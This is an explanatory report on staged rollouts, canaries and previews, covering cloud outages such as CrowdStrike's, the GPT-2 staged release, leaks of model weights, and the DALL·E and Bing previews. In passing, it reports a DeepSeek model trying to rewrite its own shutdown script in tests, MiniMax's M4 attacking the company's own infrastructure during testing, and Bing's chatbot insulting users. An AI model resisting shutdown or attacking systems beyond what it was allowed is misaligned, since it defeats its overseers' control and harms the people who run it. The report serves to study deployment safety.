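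*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that monitors software updates to Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service. It checks for sudden faults within an hour of an update and for slower ones over 30 days. In one case, it traced operating-system crashes to an update that the affected machines had received one to three days earlier. During eight months of use in 2018, it caught 155 critical failures early in the rollout of software that runs on the machines hosting customers' programs. It stopped 99.2% of suspicious rollouts before the production stage, and no bad rollout of this software caused a high-impact outage.

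The figure of 155 is a count of faults, not of the harm customers would otherwise have suffered. People can also overrule a correct warning. When the system blocked one update in the canary regions, the team responsible for the update insisted the faults were unrelated and had the rollout resumed. The team investigated properly only after a second warning in the next group of regions, and found that its update had caused the faults.

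*Deploy Safety*, a report from the workplace messaging service Slack, says that customer hours of disruption caused by changes to the service had fallen 90% from their peak by January 2025, about a year and a half after the firm began a programme to make its releases safer. This is the right quantity to measure because it captures harm to customers directly, but the comparison is weak. Disruption tends to fall after an unusually bad period anyway, and the programme changed the firm's culture as well as its rollout methods.

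### What the measurements leave out

Most of these systems measure what software can record automatically, such as crashes, delays and clicks. AI products also crash and slow down, so the results should apply well to those faults. But these measurements would not reveal that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice or helped someone write a fraudulent email, because the server records both as successful requests.

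Engagement can even rise when a product harms its users. A companion app that makes a lonely person more dependent may get longer and more frequent visits. Xia and colleagues describe a similar problem in ordinary software, where showing more advertisements raises revenue in the short term but may drive people away later. A controlled rollout would correctly show that such a change had increased the chosen metric, and the firm might launch it for that reason.

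Almost all of this research comes from people studying their own employers' systems. Xia and colleagues all worked, or had worked, on the Microsoft team that provides the experiments. Netflix removed the scales from some of its graphs for confidentiality. Insiders have data that nobody else could obtain, but firms have more reason to publish a fault caught in 11 seconds than one they missed. Anyone can check the statistical methods, but outsiders can't check the claims about how much those methods help.

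Some evidence suggests that live tests find problems in AI features that earlier tests miss. Developers usually begin with offline evaluations, which score a system on prepared tasks before any user sees it. The music service Spotify rolls back about 42% of its experiments to prevent damage to measures such as crash rates and how long people stay subscribed. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* notes that offline evaluation had flagged none of the problems that led to these rollbacks. The 42% figure covers Spotify's experiments in general, many of which may not involve AI.

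### Canary tests on AI models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that canary groups can miss a decline in the quality of a model's answers. It usually checks changes with evaluations, spot checks and small canary groups. On 5 August 2025, a fault began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server, which made the answers worse. On 29 August, an unrelated change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share of misrouted requests to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.

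Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Two other faults appeared in late August, and the mixture of symptoms looked like random variation. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. User complaints eventually prompted the investigation.

The main obstacle was probably the difficulty of grading answers reliably, rather than a shortage of data. Netflix can tell from a single signal that a programme has started, but no comparable signal shows that a piece of advice or computer code is good. If every misrouted request produced a poor answer, and 5% of answers were poor anyway, an experiment could detect the extra 0.8 percentage points with about 12,000 reliably graded answers in each group, a small number for a service with millions of users.

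A similar failure occurred in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Between March and April, the company lowered the tool's default level of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted its record of earlier reasoning, and told it to write shorter replies. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of evaluations, run only after complaints, showed a 3% drop on one test, a change too small for Microsoft's staff rings to have detected. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic promised broader evaluations, gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release. It also said that more of its staff would use the public version, because experiments on the internal version had made the bug harder to reproduce.

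A developer may update a hosted model without telling the firms that build products on it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that these firms block an update until it passes tests for the specific risks of their product. In trials on several model versions, such tests revealed declines that did not show in overall scores. However, the tests are run offline, without live users.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes the closest counterpart to Netflix's method. The test compares how two versions of a model behave on the same prompts, and it limits false alarms no matter how often the tester checks the results. Hundreds of prompts can be enough to detect a change. Because the test needs only the model's answers, a regulator or customer could run it without the developer's data. However, the result depends on having prompts that bring out the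 behaviour in question.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running a live canary, sending 5–10% of traffic to a new prompt for 24 to 48 hours while monitoring speed, errors and user feedback. This advice is based on illustrative scenarios, not a live trial. Anthropic's experience with canaries and user feedback shows that a fault could persist for much longer than two days without a clear signal.

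*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the few direct comparisons of results with and without a canary. The researchers note that canary methods for machine-learning models have received little formal study. Their simulations used prediction models that need retraining as conditions change, which are much simpler than chatbots. With a canary, each retrained model handled 20% of cases before handling all of them, and the old model stayed available in case the new one did worse.

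The cautious system did worse than the simpler alternatives in some cases, although the researchers had expected it to match or beat them everywhere. When retraining was weighted no more heavily than a single wrong prediction, removing the canary stages improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams. Delay is a likely reason. Under the default settings, the canary stages delayed each update by about 3,700 cases, partly because the system had to wait for the correct answers before it could compare the models. The outdated model kept making mistakes until a better one passed.

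Sadeghian and colleagues counted every wrong prediction as equally harmful. A canary release would be more useful if a faulty update could cause one very harmful error and the canary group revealed the fault before that error occurred. Their result is most relevant to updates that fix a known problem, because each day of testing leaves most people using the version that is already doing harm.

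## Software failures that reached everyone at once

Outages provide evidence about changes that firms release to everyone at once, which controlled experiments don't cover. When a faulty update breaks computers around the world, the company responsible usually publishes a detailed account, which readers can use to estimate how much harm a gradual rollout would have prevented. This evidence is observational, because there is no staged release of the same update for comparison.

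### CrowdStrike's faulty file

The security company CrowdStrike makes the Falcon sensor, a program that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company updated the sensor in two ways. New code went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Instructions about which suspicious behaviour to look for went to all customers at once. The sensor reads these instructions as data, so CrowdStrike could send new ones without changing the code.

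In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of its sensor software that could look for a new kind of attack. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch in this version, which defined 21 inputs for the new feature but supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first four sets of instructions accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it.

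At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more sets of instructions, one of which required a specific value for the 21st input. The company's validator, which checks files before release, passed the file because it was also written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. When the sensor looked for the missing input, it read past the end of its list and crashed. Windows crashed too, because part of the sensor runs in the core of the operating system.

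Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. At a U.S. House hearing that September, the committee's chairman described grounded flights, cancelled medical procedures and emergency calls that did not go through.

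### Why the correction did not reach broken machines

CrowdStrike replaced the faulty file after 78 minutes, and machines that first came online after that were safe. A machine that already had the faulty file needed to start up and connect to the internet to download the replacement, but CrowdStrike's sensor loads early and could crash Windows again before the download arrived.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart their machines. If a machine kept crashing, someone had to repair it by hand, and an encrypted disk might also require a recovery key. CrowdStrike had corrected the fault at its source in little over an hour, but it took until 24 July for about 97% of sensors to come back online and until 29 July, ten days after the fault, for about 99%. A faulty version of a hosted AI model doesn't require repairs on customers' machines, because it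 runs on servers the developer controls.

CrowdStrike then began to stage its instructions as well as its code. It now sends each new set to a canary group and then to increasingly larger groups, pausing to take measurements after each step. Customers can also choose when to receive updates. "We are now treating the content updates as code," Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told Congress, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*.

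### What a 1% first ring would have spared

If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a random 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed and about 8.4 million would have been spared. Channel Insider (2024) reports that the affected organisations lost an estimated $5.4 billion. If losses were proportional to the number of machines, a 1% release would have reduced them to $54 million. They might have been even lower, since a company's technicians can repair 1% of its computers much faster than all of them.

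This estimate assumes that the ring would have been typical of the whole group and that the first stage would have lasted no longer than the actual 78 minutes. During a day-long stage, more machines in the ring would have crashed as people switched them on. The estimate also assumes that CrowdStrike would have noticed the crashes and halted the release. Because the crashed machines could not start up and report errors, the monitoring system would have had to treat a lack of reports as a warning. If the chance of halting the release in time were 90%, the formula for relative harm would give 0.01 + 0.10, or 0.11, which is about 935,000 crashed machines on average.

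The fault would probably have been easy to detect, because it crashed machines soon after they loaded the file. Releasing the file to a first ring of a thousand computers would have revealed it, but so would one suitable test computer in CrowdStrike's office, so the outage is evidence for better testing as much as for staging. CrowdStrike now tests every new set of instructions before release, and the sensor checks that it has the right number of inputs. A first ring can also expose faults that nobody thought to test for.

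### Google Cloud and Cloudflare

Two outages in 2025, one at Google Cloud and one at Cloudflare, followed a similar course. Google Cloud rents computing services to other firms, and Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. The table is based on Google (2025), the full Google report reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), and Cloudflare (2025).

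| | Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What went out without stages | Policy data with blank fields | An oversized file for detecting automated traffic |
| Speed | Worldwide within seconds | Rapidly to the whole network, with a new file every five minutes |
| Recovery | About 2 hours in most regions, and up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one large region | About 3 hours for most traffic, and more than 5½ hours for all services |
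| Promises | Spread data in steps, with time to detect problems, and put new code in critical programs behind switches | Check internal files as strictly as customers' files, and add more emergency off switches |

Google's fault was in a program that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google added code for further quota checks and released it region by region. The faulty part never ran during the rollout because no policy used it yet. When a policy with blank fields arrived two weeks later, the program crashed repeatedly in every region.

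Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes but needed 40 minutes to switch off the faulty part everywhere. In the large region that recovered last, restarting programs overloaded the database they all used. The rollout in May had followed the usual stages but could not have found this fault. Google says it would have caught the fault if it had put the new code behind a feature flag, a switch that turns a feature on for a few projects at a time.

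Cloudflare's file listed the traits that a machine-learning model uses to recognise automated traffic. Engineers were gradually changing permissions in the database that generated the file, and the updated parts of the database returned duplicate entries. The duplicates pushed the file from its usual 60 or so traits past the limit of 200, and the software that routes traffic failed.

Only part of the database had changed, so good and bad files alternated at first. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. The gradual database change made the fault harder to diagnose because every file still went to the whole network at once.

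Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, before it had finished making its configuration changes gradual. According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. They were gradually increasing how much of each web request the firewall could inspect. An internal testing tool could not handle the increase, so they turned the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. This triggered a years-old bug, which affected customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes.

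Cloudflare turned off the tool with a safety system designed to disable faulty firewall rules quickly. An emergency switch has to work everywhere at once, so a firm cannot simply stage its use, but it can test the switch in advance on every kind of rule it might have to disable. Cloudflare had never used this switch on a rule of that type.

### Staged code and unstaged data

CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare all released their program code in stages but exempted some of the data or settings that controlled it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says new software went first to traffic from the company's own employees and then to growing shares of customers, while configuration changes went everywhere immediately. Staging only the code can miss faults that depend on both code and data. At CrowdStrike and Google, the faulty code passed through its stages without trouble because the data that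 would trigger the fault had not yet arrived.

KL and colleagues cite industry reports that configuration and deployment changes are the most common trigger of outages at cloud providers. In October 2021, a routine configuration change to Meta's main network made all the company's services unreachable worldwide for six hours.

The same gap can arise in AI products. Anthropic made Claude Code's work worse by instructing it to write shorter replies, without changing the underlying model. A developer that releases new models in stages but changes their instructions, safety filters or traffic routing for everyone at once risks the kind of failure CrowdStrike had.

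Cloudflare's *Code Orange* update of May 2026 says the company now stages configuration changes to products that handle customer traffic. Cloudflare predicts that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible, given how quickly the fault appeared, but it is the company's own forecast. Cloudflare (2026) also traces an outage on 20 February to a change that engineers had made under the same safety programme to replace a risky manual process.

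### A Windows update stopped after two days

Microsoft's October 2018 update to Windows 10 shows that a partial rollout can help even after earlier warnings have failed. The company released the update on 2 October, at first only to people who clicked "check for updates". Some of them found that files were missing.

The fault affected people who had moved a standard folder, such as Documents, but left files in the old location. Users had complained about empty duplicate folders after the previous update, so Microsoft wrote code to remove them. Combined with another change, that code also deleted old folders that still contained files. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) says the company paused the rollout after two days and had reports of data loss from 1 in 10,000 installations.

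KitGuru's *Microsoft continues to rollout Windows 10 1809 update* applied this rate to 700 million Windows 10 users and concluded that the bug could have affected 700,000 systems. The correct figure is 70,000, and even that is only a rough estimate of the damage from a full release. The rate applies to people who had installed the update, and people who seek out new updates may organise their files differently from everyone else. Microsoft did not give the number of installations, but if 1% of users had installed the update before the pause, about 700 would have lost files. The permanent losses were probably smaller than the reported ones, because most of the missing files turned out to be recoverable (Tyson, 2018, *Microsoft re-releases the Windows 10 October 2018 Update*).

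Members of Windows Insider, Microsoft's public testing programme, had reported the deletions months earlier, according to KitGuru. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a group of 30,000 testers has a 95% chance of including at least one case. The testers had found the fault, but Microsoft failed to act on their reports. It later let testers mark how severe a problem was, so that serious faults would stand out even if few people reported them. The update returned in mid-November, about six weeks after its first release.

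### Why famous outages can mislead

Outages get studied because they are large. When a firm stops a bad change at 1% of its machines, it seldom publishes a report. Few famous outages will therefore come from staged changes if staging works well. The same will be true if firms rarely stage the kinds of changes that fail most often.

A fair comparison of code and data changes would need the number of each as well as the number of failures. After the outage, CrowdStrike was still releasing 10 to 12 content updates a day, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024), and it changes its code less often. Cloudflare regenerates and distributes one file every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year. If a firm makes 99 data changes for every code change, and each change is equally likely to cause an outage, data changes will cause 99% of outages even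 if staging the code achieves nothing.

The best evidence in these reports is therefore the sequence of events, which shows how a fault spread and how soon it became visible. The sequences support staging, but the cases are unusually favourable to it because the faults at CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare caused obvious failures soon after the bad data arrived. A slower or less visible fault could pass through several release rings, as the file-deletion bug did at Microsoft.

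The companies also write most of these reports themselves, and a promise to add stages reassures customers whether or not the stages would have worked. One company's promise does not always lead others to add stages. At the House hearing, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Eric Swalwell, pointed out that the security firm Symantec had begun releasing updates incrementally after a faulty one crashed Windows machines in 2007. CrowdStrike adopted the practice for its threat instructions 17 years later, after its own failure.

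### The cost of delaying security updates

Security companies have a good reason to send some updates to everyone at once. While a new defence is being released in stages, attackers can still use the method it blocks against customers who haven't received it. CrowdStrike now lets customers take updates early, later or not at all. Meyers told Congress that customers who wait risk missing the latest information about threats, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates*.

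Whether staging is worthwhile depends partly on how many harmless updates it delays for each disaster it prevents. CrowdStrike said in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024) that it had gone a decade without such an incident. If it sent ten updates a day over that decade, it sent about 36,500 in total, and the estimated loss of $5.4 billion comes to about $148,000 per update. If delaying a typical update allowed attackers to do more damage than that across all customers, staging would cost more than the outage it prevented. The true rate of updates probably varied, and the companies' reports don't estimate the damage from delay.

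The first stage can be very short when a fault is obvious. Even ten minutes might have spared most of CrowdStrike's customers. Cloudflare now says that changing its whole network almost instantly is "rarely necessary". Choosing the length is harder when a new security rule might block legitimate activity that occurs only at certain times, such as a company's monthly payroll. A ten-minute stage would probably miss that fault, but a month-long stage would leave most customers without the new defence in the meantime.

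## Releasing model weights in stages

A developer cannot recall model weights once they are public, whereas technicians could repair the machines that CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed. To prevent harm from open weights, staging has to work before the complete model can be downloaded.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would not publish the full GPT-2 model because the model wrote such convincing fake news. It released a much smaller version instead. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), the company began to call its approach a "staged release" only in May, when it published the second version.

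The table gives each version's size in parameters. The last column shows how credible people found its text in a survey by Cornell University researchers. OpenAI reported the survey results when it released the full model.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
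| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

Four research organisations studied the unreleased full model under agreements with OpenAI. Besides the work at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism looked at how extremists might use GPT-2, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could recognise the text it generated.

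In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the result reflects the model working with a human editor. In later tests, credibility scores barely rose between the August version and the full model released in November, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model. This is the clearest case of research during the stages informing a decision. It also shows that withholding the full model after August held back little, since the August version already accounted for more than three quarters of the rise in credibility between the May version and the full model.

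The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on texts from four ideological positions, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each.

Detecting machine-written text proved difficult. In August, OpenAI estimated that a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached only the low to mid-90s. By November, it had built one that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, then in a million posts of which 1% were machine-written, it would correctly flag 9,500 and wrongly flag 49,500. OpenAI concluded that the detector was not accurate enough to use alone, but published it to help other researchers, accepting that this would also help people evade detection.

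Much of this research did not depend on releasing the smaller models. OpenAI gave its partners private access to the full model and could have done so without publishing anything. The public versions mainly let other people try the technology, for example by building a tool that completes computer code.

### Useful research or a harmless model?

Supporters of the staged release valued the research and the precedent. Peter Eckersley, then research director at the Partnership on AI, called it "a useful experiment" that had shown how many details developers must get right. Other groups copied the approach, including the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which at first held back the large versions of their text generator, Grover.

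Critics thought the danger was too small, or the model too easy to copy, for the delay to matter, and some dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staging was not particularly useful for work that others could replicate so easily, though it might set a precedent. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, five times the size of the original. By November, the delay was more a test of staged release than a way to keep such models out of circulation. OpenAI acknowledged that month that others had released larger language models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

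Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had recreated GPT-2, argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models are the best tools for recognising their own text. OpenAI's results partly support him, since detectors trained on the output of larger models were more accurate. But OpenAI had published samples of that output in May, so researchers could train detectors without the weights. The samples were less useful if someone retrained the model, because retraining made its text harder to detect.

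By November, OpenAI had still found only discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, and no cases of it. This cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI would have found the same thing if the model were harmless, if the staged release had worked, or if misuse had gone unnoticed.

The evidence is weaker still because OpenAI published this finding along with the full model, when it had seen the public use only the three smaller versions and other groups' replicas. A surge of misuse after November would have suggested that the delay had at least postponed some harm, though the absence of one would not have settled the dispute. OpenAI had also said that malicious use of the August version, or a finding by one of its partners, could change its plans. Neither did, so the episode does not show whether the company would stop a staged release once it had begun.

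The staged release of GPT-2 shows that a developer can use a pause to learn about a model, but it provides almost no evidence about how much harm the pause prevented.

### Two leaks

The first stage of release for Stable Diffusion, the image generator whose weights leaked after 12 days, combined hosted access with limited release of the weights. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* says that approved researchers could obtain the weights while more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day. The company said the testing had given it "numerous insights" but did not list them. It described only one use of the testers' feedback, which was to select training images that people would find beautiful.

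AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August 2022, records that Stable Diffusion reportedly leaked on the forum 4chan before its release, and that users there made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. Stability AI officially released the model on 22 August, according to Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, so the leak brought public access forward by less than a week. People have since used the model to create child sexual abuse material, according to Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion*. Most of the later misuse would probably have occurred without the leak, because Stability AI was already about to publish the weights.

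Meta restricted access to its language model LLaMA without announcing when the restriction would end, and a leak bypassed it. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, published on 24 February 2023, presented the model as a way to help researchers who lacked large amounts of computing power. Only approved applicants could download the weights. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that someone posted the weights on 4chan on 3 March as a torrent, a file that lets people download data from one another. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta said it would continue its open research.

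Three months later, US senators Hawley (2023) and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta about the leak. They said people had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also noted that Stanford researchers had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot based on LLaMA, after it gave false and troubling answers. The senators worried about fraud because LLaMA would write a letter pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. But they gave no example of a fraud committed with LLaMA, and said the full scope of abuse remained to be seen.

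A small number of known misuse cases is weaker evidence of low harm for a leaked model than for a hosted one, because Meta has no records of what a criminal does with LLaMA on a private computer.

Both companies gave weights to people they had approved, and each additional recipient raised the risk of a leak. If each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, a leak is about 10% likely with 100 recipients, 63% likely with 1,000 and 95% likely with 3,000. A larger group is more likely to see a rare harm, but the weights are also more likely to leak before the developer can fix the flaws the group finds.

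Senators Hawley and Blumenthal asked Meta whether it had considered using an API or a restricted environment on its own computers instead of distributing the weights. Either would have let researchers query the model without holding a copy. They conceded that full access allows research that closed systems do not, and that it lets more people find and fix weaknesses. Some of that benefit is lost while the weights stay private.

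### Hosting first and publishing later

The usual remedy is to host a model first and publish its weights only if nothing alarming emerges. That takes longer than Stability AI allowed. Solaiman says there is no standard interval between stages, but that substantial research on a model's effects on people and society generally takes several weeks, and sometimes months or years. Developers also need to protect the weights while the model is hosted.

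Even a long hosted stage can give false reassurance, because people are testing a different product from the one they will later download. A hosted model usually sits behind filters that block dangerous requests and replies, and those filters stay on the developer's servers when the weights are released. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with filters active and 40% of the time without them.

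People using a hosted model generally cannot retrain it as freely as someone who has its weights. A developer therefore needs to imitate what a hostile user might do with the weights, as the Middlebury researchers did with GPT-2. Developers can still discover uses during the hosted stage that nobody thought to test.

### How developers handle open weights now

OpenAI postponed its open-weight gpt-oss models twice in 2025. The first delay, in June, was because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). On 11 July, the week before the planned launch, chief executive Sam Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas" because once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, who led the research, also said the model "can't be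 deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The models came out on 5 August, about three weeks after the abandoned date.

Delaying a launch for more tests is a different precaution from staging it, because a developer's own tests cover only what its testers think to try. Altman's announcement also set no standard the model had to meet, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the extra weeks reduced any risk.

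DeepSeek published more explicit conditions on 3 December 2026. Under the new policy, approval to host a model does not include approval to publish its weights. The company compares each model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It judges each area separately, because a model with a mediocre overall score could still be the most dangerous in one of them.

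| Ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety checks |
| Equal to or above that model, but below the leading closed models | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased rollout, and approval by an ethics committee |
| Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and documented evidence of a sufficient margin below the company's limits for unacceptable risk |

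Every model that DeepSeek proposes to publish must be tested without the filters of its hosted service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This directly addresses the weakness of a hosted preview, where those filters are in place.

Comparing a model with other open-weight models is a sensible way to measure added harm, since a weaker model gives criminals little they could not already download. But the comparison can also loosen the rules over time. If a rival publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's next model may fall into the lowest tier even if it is no safer than the last one. If every developer used the same comparison, one careless release would lower the requirements for all of them.

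DeepSeek's policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and the company does not promise to publish its full analysis of the most capable models. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts invited when needed. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Liu (2026) doubts whether companies will keep such voluntary commitments when they conflict with commercial interests.

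Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, restricted some capabilities in the public version of its M4 model and said it would offer them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The company says that during testing, M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes and found serious unknown flaws in widely used software. The model also attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure, which led the company to strengthen its defences. In a downloadable model, such a restriction protects people only if users cannot restore the missing abilities through further training. MiniMax would need to try this itself before relying on the restriction.

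These precautions are still voluntary and recent. Chinese companies were still publishing powerful open-weight models as of August 2026, and Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government had not yet decided how to balance openness with control.

### The value of a reversible stage

A developer cannot withdraw model weights once people have downloaded them, so catching a flaw before release prevents more harm than it would with a hosted model. Suppose a dangerous flaw would do one unit of harm a month if everyone had the model. The developer could repair a hosted version in a month, but people would keep using downloaded copies for two years. A preview with a 20% chance of finding the flaw would prevent 0.2 units of expected harm if it came before a hosted launch, and 4.8 units if it came before the release of the weights. If 1% of users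 took part in the preview for a month, it would cause 0.01 units of harm.

The two years in this example are more realistic for misuse than for malfunctions, because someone whose model invents facts or deletes files will usually install a corrected version, but a fraudster will keep the version that works for fraud. Publishing a better model later can therefore repair much of the damage from an ordinary fault but very little from a dangerous capability.

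After a small preview, a developer can widen hosted access until everyone can use the model, then wait several months before deciding whether to release the weights. Wider use exposes rare faults that a thousand testers would miss. But the wait delays people who need to run the model on their own machines, including some who would use it for defence, and it keeps dangerous abilities from criminals only until another developer publishes a comparable model.

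## Previews, waitlists and test groups for AI products

The amount of harm prevented by the early stages of an AI launch depends on who gets access and for how long, what problems come to light and who finds them, what the firm changes, what appears only after wider release, and what the firm measures. If a security researcher finds a problem before the early stage begins, little of the harm prevented by fixing it is due to that stage.

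### Hand-picked users of DALL·E 2

In April 2022, OpenAI gave about 400 people access to DALL·E 2, which turns written descriptions into pictures. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reports that 23 outside researchers had searched the model for flaws in February, and that one of their main suggestions was to admit only trusted users at first. The first users were OpenAI employees and board members, plus academics and artists the company had picked. They could not use the pictures commercially.

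Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had made more than 3 million pictures by 18 May. Fewer than 0.05% of the pictures that people downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations of OpenAI's content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those, so the confirmed rate was below 0.015%. Jang did not say how many pictures people had downloaded or shared, but even if it was all 3 million, there were fewer than 450 confirmed violations.

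The rate is low, but these users had good reason to behave. OpenAI had chosen them, closed the accounts of people who broke the rules, and asked everyone not to share realistic pictures with faces. The figure also leaves out pictures that users made but didn't download or share.

OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that during the preview the company blocked uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, and made its filters more accurate. It also began varying the people in pictures when a request did not specify race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after this change.

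Early users had flagged biased pictures, which helped OpenAI design and test this last change, but they did not discover the bias. According to Vox, OpenAI's document on the model's risks already gave examples of it, including the model's pictures of lawyers and flight attendants. The preview helped the company fix a known fault, which is weaker evidence for staging than finding a fault that earlier tests had missed.

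In May 2022, OpenAI planned to admit up to 1,000 people a week from its DALL·E waitlist. On 20 July, it began inviting a million people "over the coming weeks" and selling credits for extra pictures, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). At the earlier pace, a million invitations would have taken 19 years. OpenAI ended the waitlist in September, when more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million pictures a day, according to its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). At that rate, users made as many pictures in a day and a half as they had in the preview's first six weeks.

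OpenAI said its improved safety systems had made wider access possible. VentureBeat's *OpenAI removes DALL-E beta waitlist, tests API* noted that two competing image generators, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, had opened to the public that summer. Both explanations are hard to test because OpenAI did not update the violation rate from May in its announcements of the beta and the end of the waitlist.

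Before DALL·E 3's public release, early testing let OpenAI measure how often it produced images of public figures. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that in more than 100,000 requests, under 2.6% of results, about 3,500 images, showed public figures. The company extended its safeguards in response.

### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023 and opened it to testers from a waitlist. In the first week, people in more than 169 countries tried it. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of testers gave its answers a thumbs-up, but that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into replies Microsoft had not intended. The company thought long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

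The next day, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a long and disturbing conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney. The preview had launched with no limit on conversation length, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. Microsoft then limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day. This removed the conditions for the worst behaviour and had little effect on most people, since only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft soon raised the session limit to six questions and added a counter and a choice of tones. It later raised the limits to 15 questions per session and 150 per day.

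Microsoft's preview of Bing chat in February 2023 is a good example of a hosted preview leading to a quick repair. Within ten days of the launch, Microsoft had found that long conversations made bad replies more likely and had limited their length for all users. Journalists taking part in the preview found some of the worst replies, so both the preview and outside scrutiny contributed to the repair.

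However, the fault had already appeared at an earlier stage. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* describes a complaint on a Microsoft forum from a user in India, where the company had been testing a version of the chatbot. The chatbot had told her she was "irrelevant and doomed". A support worker replied by asking whether the post was about Bing. Fortune (2023) dates the complaint to 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch.

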